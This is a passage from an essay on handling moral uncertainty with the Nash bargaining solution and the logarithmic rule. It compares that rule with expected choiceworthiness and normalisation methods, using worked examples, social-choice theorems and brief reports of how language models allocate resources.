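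Some evidence points the other way. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe report that over 80 per cent of participants judged the Nash outcome in one scenario to be immoral. They also discuss Nash equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but these are distinct from the Nash product. People may also accept something as the best compromise without thinking it moral.

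In Moore and colleagues' main scenarios, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in most conditions it did no better than chance at finding the proposal that both rules recommended, so it was probably not applying either rule. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that people and models divide goods differently, mainly because models give less weight to making everyone's value equal.

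Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models hand out tasks to 12 smaller models of varying ability. Most favoured efficiency and produced great inequality. The score was equality multiplied by efficiency. The best model scored 30.1, while giving each task to whichever recipient had received the fewest scored 36.5. Equality and efficiency were both measured across the whole group, so a high score does not mean that a model maximises the product of the recipients' gains.

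### What people can gain by misreporting

If a system learns its reward functions from people, those people may try to influence it by misreporting what they want. Under the logarithmic rule, exaggerating every number by the same factor has no effect because the scale cancels, but misreporting the relative value of different things can work.

In *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) give an example with two people and one unit each of two resources, A and B. The first person values B half as much as A, and the second values B a quarter as much as A. If both are honest, the first person gets all of B and a quarter of A, worth 0.75 to her. If she claims to value B only slightly more than a quarter as much as A, she still gets all of B, and she gets three eighths of A as compensation. Her share is now worth about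 0.875 by her true values, a gain of 17 per cent. Zeng and colleagues trained a neural network to adjust the allocation, which greatly reduces such gains but lowers the Nash product somewhat.

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) studies voters who name the projects they approve of and care about the share of the budget those projects receive. Suppose the first of four voters approves of X and Y, the second only of X, the third of Y and Z, and the fourth only of Z. The Nash rule splits a budget of 100 equally between X and Z, so the first voter's projects get 50. If she hides her approval of X, the rule gives X 25 and the other two projects 37.5 each. Her projects now get 62.5, because the second voter's approval still secures 25 for X.

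Aziz and colleagues prove that a voter cannot more than double their value by misreporting under the Nash rule, even if voters can report any concave value function. A group also cannot misreport in a way that more than doubles every member's value. Replacing the logarithm with another strictly concave function cannot lower this limit. In simulations with 100 voters and ten projects, at least one voter could always gain by misreporting, but the largest available gain averaged only 11 to 18 per cent. Under a rule that puts the worst-off voter first, it averaged over 70 per cent. These results assume that each person votes once, so they do not cover someone who submits many reports under different names.

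## Whether the rule avoids comparing value hypotheses

Under the logarithmic rule, a person or moral theory gains nothing by multiplying all its values by the same factor. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this among the main advantages of bargaining over maximising expected choiceworthiness. They illustrate it with Jane's choice between fertility, contraception and bed nets. If every value on the anti-natalist theory is ten times as large, the product of the two theories' gains is ten times as large for every way of spending the money. Bed nets still give the highest product, so Jane should still buy them. Two people can strike a bargain without first finding an exchange rate between their utilities, and Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that the same is true of theories.

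For the same reason, an improbable theory can't dominate a decision just because it assigns enormous values. In a case called Lives or Souls, you are almost certain that you should give to a malaria charity that saves children's lives, but you have a tiny credence in a religion on which converting people saves their souls from eternal damnation. Suppose that credence is 0.1 per cent, saving a soul costs as much as saving a life, and a soul is worth a million lives. If you maximise expected choiceworthiness, you give all the money to missionaries, because the expected value of paying to save a soul is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives. Under the logarithmic rule, you give them about 0.1 per cent of the money, and you would give them no more if a soul were worth a trillion lives.

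John Nash derived his bargaining solution in 1950 from four axioms, one of which is that rescaling a bargainer's utilities doesn't change the outcome. The calculation with the factor of ten therefore confirms something he assumed, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks larger values should carry more weight.

### Two readings of the logarithm

Whether the rule avoids intertheoretic comparisons depends on what the logarithm describes. Suppose that value on each hypothesis is the logarithm of its share, and that the agent maximises expected choiceworthiness. For the budget of 100, the agent maximises 0.6 log x + 0.4 log(100 − x), which is the same formula as the logarithmic rule. On this reading, doubling a hypothesis's share is an equally large gain on either hypothesis, so raising A's share from 30 to 60 is as large a gain on A as raising B's share from 20 to 40 is on B. That is an intertheoretic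 comparison, and it is easy to miss because, apart from the credences, the factor in front of each logarithm is 1. As the derivation showed, a different factor would change the split.

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* discusses why many philosophers think such claims are meaningless. The paper lists comparisons of levels, differences and ratios of value. The claim about doublings is a comparison of differences.

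If the logarithm belongs to the decision rule instead, value on each hypothesis can still rise linearly with the resource. Apart from its credences in A and B, the agent gives equal weight to a doubling on each, but it doesn't have to believe that the two doublings are equally good. Similarly, an election official can count every vote once without believing that all voters care equally about the result.

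The agent does need a zero point on each hypothesis, because "twice as much" has no meaning without one. For example, 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F. Moving the zero point can change the split completely, as it did with offsets, so people who disagreed about scales may disagree about zero points instead. But they can specify a zero point as an outcome, such as B's projects receiving nothing, without judging how good that outcome is compared with anything on A.

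The result also depends on placing the zero point at the bottom. If the agent instead measured how far each hypothesis falls short of receiving the whole budget, and minimised the product (100 − x)^0.6 × x^0.4, scale factors would still cancel. But the product would be zero whenever one hypothesis received everything, so those two divisions would tie for best and 40/60 would be the worst.

An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt helps show which reading an agent intends. The agent has equal credence in A and B, and the results of its options may depend on a coin toss.

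| Option | Gains on A and B if heads | Gains on A and B if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Varying | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Constant | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

If the logarithm is part of the rule, the agent first averages over the coin toss. The varying option then has an expected gain of 1.5 on both hypotheses, while the constant option has 2 on A and 1 on B. The geometric expectation is 1.5 for the varying option and about 1.41 for the constant one, so the agent prefers the varying option. If the logarithm describes value, the agent averages the logarithms of all four numbers in each row. Both rows contain two 2s and two 1s, so the options tie.

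Many people who want to split a donation would refuse to allocate all of it by lottery. That preference fits the reading on which the logarithm describes value, since the rule itself ranks the lottery and the split equally. But that reading requires an intertheoretic comparison, so these people can't easily defend their preference by saying they have avoided one.

### What is possible without a common scale

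Social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences or interests of several people, has exact results about this. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, consider ways to rank lists of utilities, with one number for each person. They require the ranking to be continuous, to favour any change that benefits everyone, and to stay the same if each person's numbers are multiplied by a separate positive factor. If all the numbers are positive, the ranking must follow a weighted geometric mean. Unlike the cake-cutting theorem, this result doesn't assume that anyone is maximising a sum.

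With two hypotheses, the result can be seen on a graph with the logarithm of the gain on A along one axis and the logarithm of the gain on B up the other. Multiplying all of A's gains by ten shifts every point sideways by the same distance, and doing the same to B's gains shifts every point upwards. If no such shift may change how the agent ranks the points, the lines joining equally good points must be straight and parallel, so the agent must be maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms.

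Weymark and Tsui also consider requiring the ranking to favour any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. With positive numbers, this only requires every weight to be above zero. But if some numbers can be zero, no ranking meets all the conditions. The product fails because, if B gets nothing, it is zero whether A gets 10 or 100, so the two outcomes tie even though the second is better on A and no worse on B.

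If negative numbers are allowed, the only rankings left are dictatorships, in which one person's utility settles every comparison. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof of this theorem. Suppose an agent would accept a loss of 1 on B for a gain of 1 on A. Multiplying A's numbers by 0.001 and B's by a million must not change this verdict, so the agent would also have to accept a loss of a million on B for a gain of 0.001 on A.

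The agent can't escape by refusing all exchanges of this kind in both directions. Nebel's argument runs as follows:

1. If all such exchanges were worse than the zero point, a loss of 1 on B alone would be worse than the zero point too. By continuity, it would also be worse than a small enough loss on A alone.
2. By the same reasoning, that small loss on A would be worse than some even smaller loss on B.
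3. But changing B's unit turns the loss of 1 on B into the smaller loss on B, and leaves the loss on A as it was. The smaller loss on B would therefore have to be worse than the loss on A, which contradicts step 2.

So either A or B must settle every conflict around the zero point, and Nebel then extends this to all comparisons. My Favourite Theory is a dictatorship of this kind, in which the hypothesis with the highest credence is the dictator. The logarithmic rule avoids dictatorship only because it is restricted to outcomes above the zero point on every hypothesis. That restriction can be serious even when a natural zero exists. For example, a hypothesis about happiness might put its zero where there is neither pleasure nor pain, but suffering would then fall below zero, where the rule does not apply.

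A theory's ranking of gambles doesn't even supply a zero point, since adding a constant to all the theory's numbers leaves the ranking unchanged. Requiring an overall ranking to stay the same when each theory's numbers are separately shifted, as well as separately rescaled, is a stricter condition, so dictatorship again follows. The Nash solution is nevertheless unaffected by both kinds of change, because it measures gains relative to a baseline outcome, whose value shifts along with all the others.

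This has a cost, because the ranking of two options now depends on the outcome that serves as the zero point. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* describes the result that makes this important, which d'Aspremont and Gevers and Amartya Sen published in 1977. Suppose a method can handle any set of utilities, is indifferent whenever everyone is, and ranks two outcomes using only people's utilities for those two. Then nothing but the numbers can matter to its ranking. The logarithmic rule gives up the last of these conditions. (Another way out is to deny that values which can't be compared require a ranking that survives every rescaling. Nebel notes that this step is controversial.)

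### The independence axiom

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, includes an axiom called *independence*. Under this axiom, an option that is at least as good as another remains so when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option. A coin toss between two equally good options is therefore exactly as good as either.

The logarithmic rule violates this axiom, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show. Suppose the agent has equal credence in A and B. One option gains 3 on A and 1 on B, and another gains 1 on A and 3 on B. The product of the gains is 3 for each option, so they tie. But a coin toss between them has an expected gain of 2 on each hypothesis, which gives a product of 4, so the rule ranks the toss above both options. They don't count this as an objection in itself, because any theory that really differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness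 must break some axiom of expected utility theory.

Garrabrant accepts the violation and gives the example of a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of getting a job in California, which would be much better for him. The following numbers fit the story.

| Choice | Value for Alice | Value for Bob | Product |
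|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

Without the chance of a job in California, the couple would choose Boston. With that chance, they plan to go to Atlanta if the job falls through. If it does fall through and they recalculate the products, they will want Boston, and someone could charge them for the switch. Garrabrant says they should keep to the plan, because Bob had the chance of a much better outcome and Alice didn't.

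That is a reasonable way for a couple to treat each other. It is harder to justify for value hypotheses, because a missed chance to fund B's projects does no good if B is true. An agent might keep to its plan for consistency, but it can't claim to owe this to A.

Critics of Garrabrant's position cite a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. Suppose every member of a group satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, the group as a whole also satisfies them, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the members are value hypotheses, dividing each hypothesis's weight by its credence gives its scale factor. An agent that meets these conditions therefore acts as if it had an exchange rate between hypotheses, whether or not it believes in one. But the theorem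 doesn't determine what the weights should be, so it gives no evidence that one exchange rate is correct.

Kaczmarek and colleagues question whether a theory of good gambles should govern moral uncertainty, and find it more attractive to look for the best compromise between theories. Lloyd adds that someone who bets on a die thousands of times will almost certainly do best by maximising expected winnings. There is no such long run with value hypotheses, so this argument doesn't support maximising expected choiceworthiness, just as Kelly's long-run argument doesn't support the logarithmic rule here.

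Lloyd also sees a danger of infinite regress. Some moral theories recommend caution about ordinary risks and others don't. If people had to treat moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts, someone unsure which of these theories is right would also be unsure how to deal with that uncertainty.

### Stakes within and between theories

Because the agent ignores scales, it also ignores some differences in what is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two kinds of difference. Stakes differ *between* theories if the gap between two options is larger on one theory than on another, which requires a common scale. Stakes differ *within* theories if one theory treats a choice as unusually important compared with other choices, and another theory doesn't. The second kind needs no common scale, and the logarithmic rule can take it into account, as it did when Jenny considered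 her two choices together.

Lives or Souls also shows the difference. Suppose that saving a life has value on both views, that saving a soul has value only on the religion, and that gains on both views are measured from the point where no good is done. The number of lives a soul is worth is then a ratio between two values within the religion. In the table, the agent has 0.1 per cent credence in the religion and a budget of 100. The middle column assumes that a life is worth the same on both views.

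| Lives that one soul is worth on the religion | Money for souls, expected choiceworthiness | Money for souls, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 trillion | 100 | 0.1 |

Both methods start to fund the missionaries once a soul is worth more than 1,000 lives. Beyond that point, expected choiceworthiness gives them everything, whereas the logarithmic rule never gives them a share larger than the credence in the religion. Multiplying *all* the religion's values by a factor, including the value of a life, would not change the last column.

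This insensitivity is less welcome in other cases. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is almost certain of consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act matter, but who hesitates to kill one person for a somewhat greater good because she has some credence in a moral rule that strongly forbids killing. Her hesitation seems right. But if her credence in that rule is 1 per cent, her only options are to kill or not to kill, and she measures gains from the worst outcome, the logarithmic rule recommends a 99 per cent chance of killing.

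Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are also unsure whether fanaticism is a mistake. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory that avoids it must be "timid", meaning that sometimes no increase in the possible reward, however large, makes up for a tiny reduction in the probability of success.

The rule's protection against fanaticism also depends on whether the agent treats her uncertainty as being about values or about facts. Heiyau spends nearly everything on insects, although she is almost sure they can't suffer. Suppose her credence that insects are sentient is one in a million, and that if they are, a dollar spent on them relieves 10¹¹ times as much suffering as a dollar spent on chickens. If she treats "insects matter" and "insects don't matter" as two value hypotheses, the rule gives insects a millionth of her budget. But she could instead hold one value hypothesis, on which all suffering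 counts equally, and treat insect sentience as an unknown fact. The rule then averages over the facts before taking the logarithm. Since a dollar for insects has 100,000 times the expected value of a dollar for chickens, the rule gives insects her whole budget.

That seems to seriously limit the claim that the rule resists fanaticism. Sentience looks more like a matter of fact than of value, although some people would disagree. The rule doesn't specify how to classify it, and in this case the classification determines where almost the whole budget goes.

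### Giving every theory the same range or variance

An agent can also calculate expected choiceworthiness without judgements about scale by using a formula to set the scales. Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst available options equal on every theory. Others prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's values are spread around their average. The agent then weights the adjusted values by credence and adds them up. The variance depends on every option rather than only the best and worst, but it changes if someone lists near-copies of an option.

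Equalising the range makes the result independent of the original scale factors, but it doesn't produce a proportional split. In the running example, each hypothesis's range runs from a share of 0 to a share of 100, so giving all 100 to A is best on the adjusted values.

The two approaches are closer when a good compromise is available, such as the earlier shared project worth 0.7 on both hypotheses. The normalised method and the logarithmic rule both put the whole budget into it when the credence in A is from 0.3 to 0.7. At a credence of 0.8, the normalised method gives everything to A's own project, while the logarithmic rule still spends two thirds of the budget on the compromise.

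They also share a weakness, which is that a new option can change the choice between existing ones. Abdullah, the grant-maker with equal credence in two views about which species count, switched from eradicating a disease to cash transfers when someone proposed cruel experiments on rats. The table shows the scores when he scales each theory from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best.

| Proposal | Score without the rat experiments | Score with them |
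|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eradicating the disease | 0.70 | 0.91 |

He makes the same switch here, and would also make it if he equalised the variance. On the view that all species count, the experiments are so bad that they widen its range from 10 to 70, which shrinks the differences between the other proposals. The remedy is again to leave the experiments out when setting the range.

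An agent could also equalise the range or variance over all possible options instead of those available now. This would make expected choiceworthiness more sensitive to stakes within a theory. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent that it is as bad as cannibalism. If the pleasure of eating meat covers 0.1 per cent of the range on the permissive view, and the wrong of eating it covers 20 per cent on the strict view, the weighted amounts are 0.0006 and 0.08, so she should refrain. If the range were equalised over only the two available options, the difference between them would cover the whole range on each view. The weighted amounts would then be 0.6 and 0.4, so she should eat the meat. However, it is difficult to say what counts as a possible option.

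Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a normalised version of expected choiceworthiness to bargaining, but later softened their verdict. The normalised version satisfies independence, and they thought resistance to fanaticism was the most plausible reason to disagree with them. Lloyd objects that the version MacAskill and colleagues favour doesn't always give theories more influence over the choices that matter more according to those theories.

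Range equalisation and the logarithmic rule both set how much a gain on A matters compared with a gain on B by convention, but their conventions differ. The logarithmic rule gives equal weight to equal percentage gains. An agent that rejects all intertheoretic comparisons can use either method, but it can't argue that only one of them is neutral.

### Are there comparisons to ignore?

Ignoring differences in stakes between theories is a mistake only if such differences exist. Lloyd considers an objection in which someone moves credence from a theory to a "hundredfold amplification" of it, which has the same rankings but on which everything matters a hundred times as much. This shift can change many decisions under expected choiceworthiness, but it changes none under Lloyd's property-rights approach or the logarithmic rule.

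He prefers to reply that units can't be compared between theories, so the amplified theory isn't a different theory in any sense that matters. He also reinterprets everyday remarks that seem to compare theories. If Laura says she once thought stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous, she may only mean that it has become worse *relative to* some benchmark, such as killing. That is a ratio within each of her views, and the logarithmic rule can reflect it if the benchmark is also at stake in the decision, as the value of a life was in Lives or Souls.

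Lloyd doesn't accept that saving a human life matters equally on two versions of utilitarianism, even when they differ only on whether animals count. He argues that the versions also disagree about humans, since only the one that counts animals ever allows harming a human to benefit animals. One could therefore argue that human lives matter more on the version that counts only humans. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that value hypotheses can't be compared.

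His argument from total and average utilitarianism is less persuasive. In Hedden's example, where the population quadruples and average happiness halves, the stakes on the two views are equal if one unit of average happiness is worth 12 billion units of total happiness. Lloyd says that such a rate causes the reverse problem for a policy that adds a billion people and lowers the average by 0.1 per cent. But at that rate, starting again from 6 billion people, the policy gains 993 million units on the total view and loses the equivalent of 12 million on the average view. The total view still has by far the larger stake, so the problem hasn't reversed. This result isn't obviously implausible either, since the average hardly changes. No single rate makes the stakes equal for both policies, but a correct rate wouldn't have to make them equal.

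An agent might reasonably conclude that some theories are comparable and others aren't. Lloyd suggests that future research could make his approach sensitive to comparisons. An agent using the logarithmic rule could group the hypotheses that share a unit, maximise expected value within each group, and apply the logarithm only between groups.

Suppose the agent has 0.6 credence in A, 0.3 in a view on which only humans count, and 0.1 in a view on which animals count too. A unit spent on humans does the same good on both of the last two views. A unit spent on animals does ten times as much good, but only on the view that counts them. If the agent applies the logarithm to all three hypotheses separately, A gets 60 of the 100, humans get about 33 and animals about 7. If it groups the last two views, A still gets 60, but animals get the other 40, because 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.3 + 0.1. Grouping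 the two views on the judgement that a human life matters equally on both therefore moves a third of the budget from humans to animals.
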